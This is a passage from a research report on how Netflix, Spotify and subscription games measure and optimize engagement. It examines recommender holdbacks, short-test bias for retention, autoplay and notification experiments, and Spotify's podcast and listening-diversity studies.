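The data fit this explanation, because the more titles members had already played, the less likely they were to keep watching the next one or rate it positively. However, better recommendations could also have replaced some titles that members would have played anyway. A statistical analysis that allowed for the additional plays couldn't establish whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse.

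Under either explanation, a system that improves by raising engagement can add plays that are worth less to members than their earlier ones. A 1.2% rise in titles played therefore probably means less than a 1.2% rise in enjoyment, though the additional plays aren't necessarily bad for members. The published results also omit retention, so they don't show whether the extra viewing kept anyone subscribed. All six authors worked for Netflix during the project, so they had data that outsiders lack, but their employer had an interest in the findings. Unlike the 2015 account, this experiment can't separate the effect of fees from that of advertising, because Netflix was selling a cheaper plan with ads by 2025.

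### What the whole recommender adds

The holdback measured only two months of improvements. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much members would watch if Netflix replaced its whole recommender with a simpler one. It uses 35 days of viewing by about two million American users and a catalog of roughly 7,000 titles.

In their model, a user plays one title or nothing each day. Each title has an appeal *v*, which depends on how well it fits her viewing history and includes a bonus if Netflix recommends it, with a separate bonus for each part of the homepage. The chance that she plays anything at all is

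*E* = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σe^*v*)

where the sum covers every title in the catalog. A recommendation raises *v* for one title, which makes her more likely to play it and less likely to play nothing. To separate the bonus from her existing tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues relied on the fact that Netflix's recommender includes some random variation in what it shows, so that it can learn from the response.

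They then changed the recommendations in the model and recalculated *E*. Engagement would fall by 4% with matrix factorization, a method Netflix was using in 2015 that infers tastes from who watched what. It would fall by 12% if everyone saw the same list of popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. Engagement here means the chance of playing something on a given day, not hours watched. For someone who watches on 20 days a month, the 4% loss is less than one day and the 16% loss is about three.

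Most viewing may begin with a recommendation, as the 80% figure from 2015 suggests, but in the model, members given random recommendations would still watch on 84% as many days as they do now. They could still search or continue a series. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts hours and the other days, but the comparison suggests that recommendations affect what members watch much more than how much they watch.

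Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some categories of titles more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model predicted shifts in viewing between titles well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual shifts. But the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as a routine test does. Giving everyone random recommendations would be a much bigger change, so the estimate of its effect depends more on the model's assumptions. The true losses could be larger than estimated, because users might stop trusting the worse recommendations.

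Users to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't see it recommended. In the model, about 51% of that difference exists because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 42% arises because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would, and only 7% comes from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. Recommendations therefore seem to work mainly by matching people with titles rather than by exposure alone. This is encouraging for the better-use claim, but Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much users benefit, because their model doesn't show why a recommendation makes someone more likely to watch.

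Netflix's internal estimates suggest that the 4% loss in engagement would cost the company about as much as a return from matrix factorization to popularity lists would have cost it in 2015. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* puts that 2015 cost at more than $1 billion. Five of the structural estimate's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

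The holdback's 0.21% rise in days with a play is about a twentieth of that 4% loss. If Netflix achieved the same gain every two months, the total would reach 13% in ten years, over three times the structural estimate for roughly that period. Either early 2025 was unusually productive or, more likely, such gains don't simply accumulate.

### How short tests mislead about retention

Netflix has evidence that short tests usually predict the results of longer ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. It used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average result over 63 days. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the predictions would have led Netflix to release a change that did significant harm over the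 63 days.

However, most of the changes had no significant effect at 63 days, which makes agreement easier. The short tests identified only 65% of the changes that the longer tests would have approved. Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for this. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, but it could run up to four times as many if each took two weeks instead of two months.

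Their review compared two weeks of a daily measure with two months of the same measure, so it shows that a short test can predict that measure over two months. It doesn't show that a rise in viewing leads to renewals. Retention is harder to predict, partly because many subscribers decide whether to renew only once a month, and fewer than half of monthly subscribers reach a renewal date during a two-week test.

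Some effects also take time to build. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop reported that a change in social media ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect halves each month, a two-week test captures about 28% of the total and a two-month test 75%.

Occasionally the long-term effect has the opposite sign to the short-term one. The workshop participants considered this rare, and thought that published research exaggerates how often it happens because reversals make interesting papers. Changes to content quality are one case where it does happen. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that pushed low-quality posts down the feed. The rules against clickbait and pages full of ads had the biggest effects. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years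 they were less active. YouTube found a similar pattern when it recommended fewer videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

A company that relied on two-week tests would have made the wrong choice in both cases. Netflix's tests in 2015 ran long enough to catch a reversal like YouTube's, but may have been too short to catch one like Facebook's.

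A test can mislead even when it measures churn directly. Ma (2024) shows this in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* with a model of a service that gains the same number of new users every month. Half of them get good recommendations and half get poor ones. A new algorithm improves quality by 75% for the poorly served half and reduces it by about 6% for the well-served half.

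With the values in Ma's simulation, monthly churn falls from 14.1% to 13.6% in the first month, so the new algorithm would look like a success in a test. Eventually churn rises to 14.6%, and the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users than before. The algorithm helps at once because it improves the service for poorly served users, who had been leaving quickly. But it also causes small additional losses among well-served users, who had been staying for a long time and made up three quarters of the total. Those losses build up slowly and eventually outweigh the gain. The number of users stays above its starting level until the seventh month, so even a six-month test could give the wrong answer. Ma's model is theoretical, and its churn is much higher than Netflix's. Lower churn would make the misleading period longer, because the mix of users would change more slowly.

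Existing members may watch more just because a change shows them unfamiliar titles, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt preferred to test on new members. But in 2015 new members had a free first month, and few cancelled before it ended, so Netflix couldn't measure their retention accurately until a month after the last of them had joined.

Proxies can also stop predicting long-term results once a company acts on them. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a service where past tests show that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but users might be no more likely to still be using the service two months later.

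Short tests can overrepresent the most active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't open the service during the test. For a subscription company, the missing users include subscribers who rarely watch. A change might get them watching again or remind them to cancel.

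## Measure the design features: autoplay and notifications on Netflix

Besides recommendations, Netflix has features that affect when members start and stop watching. Researchers have tested two of them, autoplay and notifications, by withholding each from randomly chosen members.

### How autoplay works

When an episode reaches its closing credits, Netflix shows a button for the next one. By default, autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. If autoplay is off, the episode starts only when the viewer presses the button. Each profile has its own autoplay setting, which members can change in a web browser or, according to Netflix's *How to autoplay the next episode*, in the mobile app.

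Accounts of when autoplay began differ because people use the word for two features. Netflix launched next-episode autoplay in August 2012 under the name "post-play", first on the web and the PlayStation 3 (The Next Web, *Netflix introduces post-play feature to keep you watching TV for hours*, 2012). The countdown was 15 seconds at launch (Digital TV Europe, *Netflix adds 'post-play' to aid multiple episode viewing*, 2012) and usually ten seconds in 2014 (AppleInsider, *Netflix quietly updates Apple TV channel with 'Post-Play' feature for TV shows*, 2014). In January 2014, Engadget described a new switch in the account settings that let members turn the feature off.

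The other feature automatically plays trailers and clips while a member browses the home screen. Tubefilter (2020) dates it to 2016, when a Netflix product director said the aim was to help people browse less before finding something they felt confident about watching. Many members disliked it, and on February 6, 2020, Netflix announced that they could turn it off (the post is reproduced in BGR's *Finally! Netflix Will Now Let You Turn Off The Autoplay Feature*, 2020). Sources that date autoplay to 2016 and its off switch to 2020 seem to have confused next-episode autoplay with these previews.

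The earlier date falls well before Netflix sold ads, so advertising can't explain why the company introduced next-episode autoplay. Startup Pedia quotes an online post by someone who claimed to have built the feature. According to the post, Netflix ran tests on 100,000 users and judged them by viewing time and retention, and autoplay raised hours watched by more than any other feature the company had tried. The writer couldn't remember the figures, and the claim is unconfirmed, but it fits Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's account of how Netflix judged its tests.

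### What happened when people turned it off

Brennan Schaffner, Marshini Chetty and other researchers at the University of Chicago measured the effect of autoplay from outside Netflix. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes their experiment, which ran from June to August 2023. They recruited American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week, had used the same account for at least six months and had never turned autoplay off. Of the 92 people they invited, 78 finished, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreporting the age of their accounts.

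That left 76 people, of whom 38 turned autoplay off and 38 left it on. A browser extension checked that nobody changed the setting. Each person took part for 10 to 17 days, and over 90% for no more than 12. Participants then requested their personal data from Netflix, as privacy laws entitle them to do, and gave the researchers their viewing logs. The logs covered the six months before the study, so the researchers could compare each group with its own past behavior without relying on people's memories.

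The researchers counted viewings less than ten minutes apart as one session. The table shows the averages for all participants before the study and the estimated effect of turning autoplay off.

| Measure | Before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between viewings in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
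| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No detectable change |

Sessions became almost a third shorter. The longer gaps between episodes can't directly account for this, since a few pauses of 24 seconds add up to only a minute or two, so people must have stopped earlier. They showed no sign of making up for this by coming back sooner, although a study this small could easily miss a modest change. They spent 86% of their viewing time on series rather than films, so autoplay had plenty of opportunity to affect them.

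A company would therefore see a large gain from autoplay if it measured hours watched, but might see almost none if it counted the days on which members watched something. The experiment didn't measure cancellations. If members stay subscribed because Netflix gives them reasons to return, an extra episode at the end of an evening may do less for retention than the same viewing time spread over new visits.

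### Why the 21 minutes are uncertain

Participants who turned autoplay off did not watch 21 minutes a day less than they used to. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, and it rose less in the group without autoplay. The 21 minutes is the difference between those two increases:

effect = (change with autoplay off) − (change with autoplay on) = −21 minutes

Viewing rose even with autoplay off, so it must have risen by more than 21 minutes a day with autoplay on. If the autoplay-on group started near the overall average of 50 minutes, its viewing rose by over 40% even though its members had changed nothing. The researchers attribute the rise to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know someone is studying them. Taking part may also have reminded participants of Netflix and led them to open it more often.

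Subtracting one change from the other removes this effect only if it was equally strong in both groups. Random assignment makes that true on average, but with 38 people in each group, one group could easily have reacted more strongly by chance. If individual changes in daily viewing had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of 60 × √(2/38), or about 14 minutes, and a gap of 21 minutes wouldn't be statistically significant. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the same gap would be about three standard deviations from zero and would be significant.

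The researchers' own statistical test doesn't settle this. They divided the previous six months into overlapping periods as long as the study and calculated each group's average in every period. They then expressed each group's result during the study as

*Z* = (*M* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *M* is the group's average during the study, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its averages in the earlier periods. Finally, they asked how often two randomly chosen earlier periods, one from each group, would differ by as much as the two values of *Z* did. For session length, the answer was 1.3% of the time.

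This test compares the result with each group's ordinary ups and downs. It can't measure how much people's responses to being studied vary, because nobody was studying them in the earlier periods. Those periods also overlap heavily. The 180 days contain 170 periods of 11 consecutive days, but only 16 fit without overlapping, so the test uses much less information than the number of periods suggests.

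The result for session length is more convincing. With autoplay on, sessions stayed about as long as before the study, so there was no large unexplained rise to account for. With autoplay off, they became clearly shorter. The median participant had about 138 sessions in the six months before the study, or roughly three every four days. At that rate, shortening each session by 17.6 minutes would reduce viewing by about 13 minutes a day. This rough estimate may be closer than the 21-minute figure to the effect outside a study.

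Participants may not have been watching for some of those minutes. The logs record what Netflix played, and with autoplay on, it keeps playing for a while after someone falls asleep or leaves the room. Several participants mentioned using Netflix to fall asleep. If a member slept through two 45-minute episodes once a week, that would add an average of about 13 minutes a day to her log. According to the post Startup Pedia quoted, some people at Netflix had the same doubt about the company's own tests.

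Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The researchers excluded a few people who didn't turn autoplay off as instructed, and these exclusions could only come from one group. The participants were regular viewers, so the effect on someone who watches one film a month is probably much smaller. Two weeks may be too short to show whether people get used to pressing the button and return to their old habits.

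Even so, autoplay probably has an effect. The shorter sessions and longer pauses are what we would expect if viewers had to decide whether to continue, and the post about Netflix's own tests offers some support for this. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The experiment doesn't show how much the home-screen previews add. Trailers, clips and other promotional videos made up 46% of viewings in participants' logs before the study, but less than 2% of their viewing time. Participants had already seen promotional material for 60% of the new titles they started. But Netflix chooses which trailers to show each person, so participants might have picked many of those titles anyway.

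### What viewers think of autoplay

Before the experiment, 95% of participants agreed that they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Only about one in six kept track of how many episodes they had watched. All of them had autoplay on, but 62% disagreed that they liked Netflix to play things automatically.

After trying Netflix without autoplay, about half of the group planned to turn it back on, mostly citing convenience, such as not having to get out of bed to find the remote. About a third planned to leave it off. One said that having to press the button made her aware she had reached a third episode, and another said she often didn't start the next one if she was busy cleaning. The remaining 13% were undecided. No one in the group knew the results when they answered.

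Habit may have influenced both choices. One person planned to turn autoplay on again because "I like putting things back like they were". But turning it back on meant going into the account settings, while leaving it off took no effort. Half intended to turn it back on anyway, which is fairly good evidence that many people value the feature. A third intended to leave it off, which suggests that the default doesn't suit everyone who accepts it. The researchers didn't check whether people carried out these plans.

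Interviews from an earlier study help explain why people who felt in control still watched less when they had to press a button. In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users. Autoplay and a lack of stopping cues often led them to watch more than they had planned. A stopping cue, such as the end of a book chapter, signals a good moment to do something else. The end of an episode could be one, but autoplay starts the next episode before the viewer has thought about whether to continue.

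Most of the people interviewed turned to Netflix to escape or to improve their mood, often alone. According to a University of Chicago article on the study, they were usually bored, tired or unhappy when they decided to watch. Schaffner and Stefanescu's team write that they were often willing to give Netflix some control over their time. Someone in that state may want a service that saves her from making decisions and still wish the next morning that she had stopped an episode earlier. She could truthfully say that she felt in control, since she could have stopped at any time.

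Other surveys also suggest that autoplay affects behavior, but they are weaker evidence of how much. In *The psychology of video on demand VOD consumption and binge watch*, 85% of respondents said autoplay influenced their viewing. That figure doesn't show whether they minded, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without a feature they have always used.

Viewers make similar complaints about ad-funded YouTube. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 American users and found that autoplay and recommendations did the most to make them feel less in control, while search and playlists helped them feel more in control. In 13 design sessions, users preferred interfaces that gave them more control when they had come to YouTube with something specific in mind. The study didn't compare YouTube with Netflix,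 so it can't show which service has the stronger effect. But autoplay, one of the main features YouTube users object to, also exists on Netflix, which developed it while funded by subscriptions.

### Notifications

Unlike autoplay, which lengthens a visit that has already begun, a notification can start one. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a paper about statistical methods for monitoring experiments, includes data from a Netflix test of push notifications. These messages appear on a phone even when the app is closed, and might tell a member that a particular show has come out. The test included about 2,000 members and lasted about a week.

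Each day, Netflix decided at random whether to send each member a message. The probability depended on a machine learning model's prediction of whether the member would benefit from it. The outcome measured was a "Qualified Play", meaning the member played a video for a meaningful amount of time that day.

A simple comparison of members who did and didn't get a message would be unfair, because the model favored some people over others. The analysis corrects for this by giving more weight to unlikely outcomes of the random draw. Let *W* be 1 if Netflix sent the message and 0 if it didn't, *Y* be 1 if the member had a qualified play and 0 if she didn't, and *q* be her chance of getting the message. The estimated effect is the average, over all members and days, of

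*WY*/*q* − (1 − *W*)*Y*/(1 − *q*)

If a member had an 80% chance of getting a message but didn't get one, her result counts five times, because she represents herself and, on average, four similar members who did get one.

The estimated effect was 0.17. Because *Y* can only be 0 or 1, this means a message raised the chance of a qualified play that day by 17 percentage points, for example from 40% to 57%. It doesn't mean that members watched 17% more hours. The effect was clear by the fourth day, even with so few members.

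This is a very large effect for a product change. The two months of recommender improvements in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* raised days with a play by 0.21%, or about a tenth of a percentage point for someone who watches on half of all days. But the recommender's gain applies every day, while a notification's effect may depend on notifications being rare. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* gives a hypothetical example, inspired by the Netflix test, in which messages lose their effect as people get used to them and work only if none came the day before. A week is too short to tell whether this happens with real members.

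The figure also covers only the day of the message. If a message led a member to watch a film on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, Tuesday's play would still count in full. The published result doesn't include cancellations, so we can't tell from it whether any message reminded a forgetful subscriber to leave. It also doesn't distinguish a member who was glad to hear about a new season from one who opened the app out of habit when her phone buzzed.

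### "Are you still watching?"

Netflix also pauses playback after a long stretch of inactivity to ask whether the viewer is still watching. According to Netflix, the question appears on televisions after three episodes and 90 minutes of uninterrupted viewing. On other devices, it appears after three episodes of a series in a row if the viewer hasn't touched the player controls. Netflix says it asks so that people don't lose their place in a series or use internet data when they aren't watching. It doesn't present the question as a way to help people watch less.

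The question restores a stopping cue, but it comes late. Three 45-minute episodes last two hours and 15 minutes, whereas participants in the autoplay experiment averaged 56 minutes per session before the study began. Most sessions would therefore end before the question appeared, so it is better suited to detecting when viewers have fallen asleep than to helping them stop after one episode.

Netflix has business reasons to stop playback when nobody is watching. Streaming those hours costs money and is unlikely to persuade anyone to renew, and unwatched episodes could make its recommendations less accurate. A company that cared only about profit might therefore add the same "Are you still watching?" prompt.

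Services with other sources of income also ask viewers to confirm that they are watching. The Australian broadcaster SBS does so because OzTAM, the country's official television audience measurement provider, requires this check so that viewing figures are accurate.

In 2020, a Netflix spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a "play without asking again" option for its "Are you still watching?" prompt, according to SoyaCincau's *Netflix may no longer ask you if you're still watching* (2020). Some American viewers saw the option between "Ask again later" and "I'm done", according to The Independent, and several welcomed it on Twitter. Like the participants who turned autoplay back on, they apparently preferred fewer interruptions, even though the prompt usually appeared only after three episodes.

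## Check a second medium: what Spotify's recommendations optimize

Netflix judges recommendations by viewing, but that could be specific to Netflix or to video. Spotify is a useful check because it also earns most of its revenue from flat fees, but people use it very differently. At the end of 2025, Spotify had 751 million monthly users, of whom 290 million were subscribers. Most of the others used a free version with ads, so it matters which users each result comes from.

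### How music differs from video

People often play music while they work, drive or exercise, so an extra hour of listening takes less time away from other activities than an extra hour of television. But it also reveals less about what the listener wants, because someone who doesn't skip a song may like it or may not have noticed it.

Songs are also short. At three and a half minutes each, about 17 fit into an hour, and the listener can finish or skip every one. Someone watching Netflix makes one or two such choices in that time. Spotify can quickly learn which songs people will finish, so it is tempting to judge recommendations by immediate reactions.

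Spotify's rivals offer nearly the same recordings. Three large record companies and Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, accounted for about 72% of the label music that people streamed on Spotify in 2025, and they license it to Apple and Amazon too. Someone who cancels Spotify mostly loses her playlists and recommendations based on her listening, whereas cancelling Netflix means losing series she can't watch elsewhere. In its annual report for 2025, Spotify calls personalization a "key differentiating factor" and warns that a decline in its quality could make users harder to keep. Spotify probably depends even more than Netflix on its recommendations to keep subscribers.

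### What an extra hour costs Spotify

In the first quarter of 2026, Spotify (2026) earned €4.53 billion and spent €3.04 billion, or 67% of that, on cost of revenue, which consists largely of royalties. If it owed a fixed fee for every play, heavy listeners would be expensive. But music licenses mostly promise rights holders a share of revenue, which Spotify divides according to plays. For a given country and plan, a rights holder receives roughly

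payment = *sR* × *n*/*N*

where *R* is the plan's revenue, *s* is the share that goes to royalties, *n* is the number of plays of that rights holder's music and *N* is the number of all plays.

Suppose a plan earns $10 million a month, 60% goes to royalties, and subscribers play a billion songs. Each play earns 0.6 cents in royalties. If everyone listens 10% more, each play earns about 0.55 cents, and Spotify still pays $6 million. If Spotify instead paid a fixed 0.6 cents a play, an extra hour of 17 songs would cost it about 10 cents. In the earlier example of a $15 subscription, extra use stopped being profitable when it cost 10.7 cents an hour, so a fixed fee would remove nearly all of the incentive to increase listening.

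Actual contracts are more complicated. Royalties also depend on the number of users, and at the end of 2025 Spotify had committed to about €2.7 billion in future payments under its licenses. Neither amount rises when an existing subscriber plays more songs. However, Spotify reports that some of its content costs depend on how much people consume. These likely include audiobooks, which the main subscription covers only up to a monthly allowance, and video, because one program pays creators according to their audience. An extra hour of music for a paying subscriber costs Spotify little more than delivering the data, but an extra hour of audiobooks or video may cost more.

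### More podcast listening, less variety

Spotify has tested recommendations on people who were already paying. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment that ran from April 18 to May 2, 2019, on 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries. None had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Each saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen, and the row disappeared once they had tried or followed one.

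For about half the subscribers, a neural network chose podcasts based on their music listening and demographics. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. The sole aim of both sets of recommendations was to increase podcast listening.

Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 per thousand subscribers to about 99. The number of people who played at least one podcast rose by 36.3%, so streams per listener fell by about 5%. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have tried a podcast either way played slightly fewer with personalized recommendations, so the gain came from people who would otherwise have played none.

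They measured variety with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of a listener's streams in each podcast category, such as comedy or true crime, and the sum covers all the categories she played. A listener who divides her streams equally between two categories scores 0.69, one with a 90/10 split scores 0.33, and one who plays only a single category scores zero.

Among people who played a podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations. Part of this gap may exist because personalization attracted people who tried a single podcast and stopped, so Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway. They found a drop for them too, but the estimate relies on identifying these people from their age, gender and how long they had had an account, which is limited information. A measure of the differences between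 listeners also rose by 6%.

Streams that began elsewhere in the app rose by 10.5%, so the recommendations had some effect beyond the home screen. But the effects shrank quickly or vanished once the experiment ended. Spotify briefly removed the row and later gave everyone the personalized version, so the decline shows only that a two-week head start didn't create a lasting difference.

The experiment is good evidence that Spotify tried to increase use among people who were already paying for it. It is less clear that subscription fees were the reason, because podcasts can carry ads even for premium subscribers. Spotify also had a strategic interest in podcasts, some of which its rivals couldn't offer. The published results don't include cancellations.

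### Variety and staying with Spotify

If people with varied tastes stay subscribed longer, narrower listening might matter to a subscription company. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues examined this for music in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). Their main data covered more than 100 million premium users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019.

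A measure based only on how often someone plays each song would treat two Beatles songs as being as varied as a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Anderson and colleagues instead gave every song a position in a mathematical space, based on 850 million playlists, so that songs that often appear together are close to each other. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the center of all her listening:

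*GS* = Σ *w* cos(*s*, *μ*) / Σ *w*

Here *s* is a song's position, *w* is how often she played it and *μ* is the weighted average position of her songs. The cosine is 1 when *s* points in the same direction as *μ*, so a high score means she listens to a narrow range of songs.

The researchers scored the variety of the music people chose themselves, through searches or their own playlists, separately from the music Spotify chose. Nearly everyone's own choices were more varied. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to shift from Spotify's selections toward their own playlists. This doesn't prove that recommendations narrow people's taste, since people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something new.

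The music counted as Spotify's choice also included playlists made by human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared the histories of online music listeners with French radio and found that algorithms and editors can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. The combined score may hide such differences.

Anderson and colleagues then looked at which users were still on Spotify a year later and which free users had started paying. They compared people who had played similar numbers of songs.

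| Users in July 2018 | Outcome a year later | Narrowest listeners | Most varied listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying, least active | Had left | 30 points above average | 5 points above average |
| Paying, highly active | Had left | 3 points above average | 7 points below average |
| Free, most active | Had started paying | 3 points above average | 38 points above average |

Among highly active premium users, retention differed more with how varied their listening was than with how many songs they played. This fits the earlier point that extra use brings diminishing returns.

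These are correlations, however, and devoted music fans may both explore more and keep Spotify for longer. The gap among free users may also exist because the free version limits skips and the choice of songs, so people with varied tastes gain more by paying to remove those limits. The retention figures measure whether premium users were still active, which isn't quite the same as whether they were still paying.

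If the relationship is at least partly causal, a recommender that increases immediate plays could lose Spotify subscribers later. Anderson and colleagues tested the immediate effect on 540,000 free users for a week, using seven playlists of hits from different decades. They randomly varied how Spotify selected songs from a pool of over 400 for each playlist. Choosing the songs closest to the user's taste, rather than the most popular ones, raised plays by 25.7% among people with narrow tastes and by 10.0% among people with varied tastes. Skips also rose, by 2.9% and 4.7% respectively.

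The test used plays as a proxy for satisfaction, and similarity clearly produced more plays. It was far too short to show whether anyone tired of the result, and it included only free users, so it gives no evidence about paying subscribers.

Better measures of satisfaction don't necessarily solve the problem. *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods of recommending music on Spotify, all optimized for user satisfaction. The methods increased satisfaction but reduced variety, so the researchers explored ways to make variety an explicit goal. Samsun Knight describes a theoretical model in which a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. It can predict those choices accurately and still serve listeners badly. A less precise system can do better in the long run because its mistakes reveal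 what else people might enjoy.

### Training on return visits

Spotify has also changed the period over which it judges a recommendation. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system that recommends podcasts according to how often people are likely to come back to them over about two months. The previous system chose the podcast the user was most likely to play when she saw it.

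1. An existing model estimates *P*, the chance that a user will play a podcast she has never heard if Spotify recommends it.
2. For each podcast, Spotify finds people who discovered it at least 60 days ago, anywhere in the app, and counts the later days on which each of them listened to it.
3. A second model uses these histories to predict *D*, the number of days on which this particular user would return after a first listen. It represents her tastes as a list of numbers and learns how much weight each should have for that podcast.
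4. The system gives each podcast the score *P* × (1 + *D*), and recommends the one with the highest score.

The 1 in the formula is the day of the first listen, so the score is the expected number of days she will play the podcast because of the recommendation. An example of two podcasts with invented numbers shows how this can change which one Spotify recommends.

| | Celebrity gossip | Local history |
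|---|---|---|
| Chance of a first listen, *P* | 10% | 6% |
| Expected return days, *D* | 1 | 5 |
| Score for an immediate listen | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Score over two months | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The calculation attributes all of this listening to the recommendation, even though the user might have found the podcast on her own. This is a reasonable shortcut for new podcasts. When Spotify selected podcasts to recommend to some users but never showed them the recommendations, those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the podcasts as users who saw them recommended. For podcasts that someone already knows, the system would have to subtract the listening that would have happened anyway. Maystre and colleagues worked out how to do this but had not tested it on users.

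The first experiment recommended one podcast to each user on a home-screen banner in 12 markets. Editors had picked between 3 and 74 Spotify-exclusive shows for each market. For 37% of users, all the methods in the test chose the same show. Among the others, the new system produced fewer first listens than the old one, but over 60 days people spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. Median and average listening rose by similar proportions, so a few extreme fans don't explain the result.

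The 81% applies only to the recommended show. A second experiment changed the order of a row of recommendations for nine weeks and measured the effect on all podcast listening. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than with the old system. The number of users who found a lasting new podcast, meaning one they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total, rose by 5.4% over six weeks. The gain in listening took weeks to develop, so a short test would have underestimated it.

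Both experiments show that looking further ahead can change which recommendation is best. They also give some support to the better-use claim, because returning to a podcast on another day is better evidence that someone values it than a single click. The new system accepts fewer clicks in exchange for more returns. Like Netflix's rewards for finishing a series, this penalizes recommendations that attract people and then disappoint them.

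But the target is still a measure of use. Maystre and colleagues describe their aim as long-term satisfaction, while the system counts days of listening, so someone who returns every morning out of habit counts as much as someone who looks forward to each episode. Counting days also favors podcasts that come out often, much as Netflix's use of hours favored long series. A ten-minute news podcast that a person plays on 20 days counts for more than a 90-minute interview podcast that she plays on eight, even though she spends 200 minutes on the first and 720 on the second.

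The system doesn't optimize retention either. In the underlying model, a user has a fixed chance of leaving Spotify each day, whatever she hears, so a recommendation gets no extra credit for keeping her subscribed. Training on retention directly would be difficult because one recommendation has so little effect on a user's overall behavior. Even with 2.56 million users, Maystre and colleagues couldn't detect how a single recommendation affected someone's total podcast listening over 60 days. Their own method's standard error was more than 350 times smaller, so it needed about 120,000 times less data, since the data required grows with the square of the standard error. A cancellation is probably at least as hard to trace to one recommendation, so a company optimizing for longer-term outcomes would still have to rely on proxies.

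The published results combine free and paying users, so they can't show whether the method works differently for subscribers. They also don't show whether the additional podcast listening replaced music.

### What Spotify optimizes now

By July 2024, when Maystre and colleagues revised their paper, Spotify was using the method in several parts of its app, for hundreds of millions of users. In its latest annual report, Spotify similarly tells investors that its culture "focuses on long-term user engagement", and that it often accepts lower revenue or profit in the short term if it believes a decision will improve the experience for users overall and pay off later.

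Elsewhere in its *Form 20-F*, Spotify says directly that it seeks to increase the time people spend on the service in order to raise advertising revenue. Free users who listen more can also be worth more later, since most subscribers start on the free version. For paying users, the report emphasizes personalization and retention rather than hours. This difference doesn't establish that Spotify trains separate recommenders for the two groups, and the podcast experiment on premium subscribers shows that it has tried to increase listening among paying users too.

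At Spotify's investor day in May 2026, executives also presented frequent use as a strength, saying that most subscribers come back on more than 25 days a month. These subscribers have few days left to add, so further growth in their use would have to come mostly from longer listening or new kinds of content. In its summary of the event, Spotify (2026) describes a move from curation and recommendation to generation. If that comes to include making audio for individual listeners, return visits could influence what Spotify produces as well as what it recommends.

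## Compare subscription games, where less play can earn more

A Netflix member who finishes a series can choose from thousands of other titles, and a Spotify subscriber can enjoy the same album for years. Someone who has done everything in an online game has less reason to keep paying for it. Its maker may therefore earn more if people play fewer hours a day and so take longer to run out of things to do.

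### How games charge

A subscription to Blizzard Entertainment's World of Warcraft, launched in 2004, or Square Enix's Final Fantasy XIV covers a single game. In both games, many players share a fantasy world and develop their characters over months or years. Apple Arcade and Microsoft's Xbox Game Pass sell access to a library of games. These services are more like Netflix, because a subscriber who tires of one game can move on to another without cancelling.

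Many other games are free to play and sell items such as outfits, weapons or extra turns. If players spend an average of $1 on items for every 20 hours they play, each hour brings in five cents, so the game earns more when people play more, even without ads.

Subscription games often sell items in addition to charging a monthly fee. Blizzard sells pets and animals to ride in World of Warcraft, and Square Enix sells outfits for Final Fantasy XIV. The latter game's director, Naoki Yoshida, said in GameRevolution's interview *Final Fantasy XIV* that he would consider selling items that change how a character looks but not ones that make it stronger. These sales give a company some reason to want people to play more, since a new outfit is worth more to someone who plays every day.

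### Making the content last

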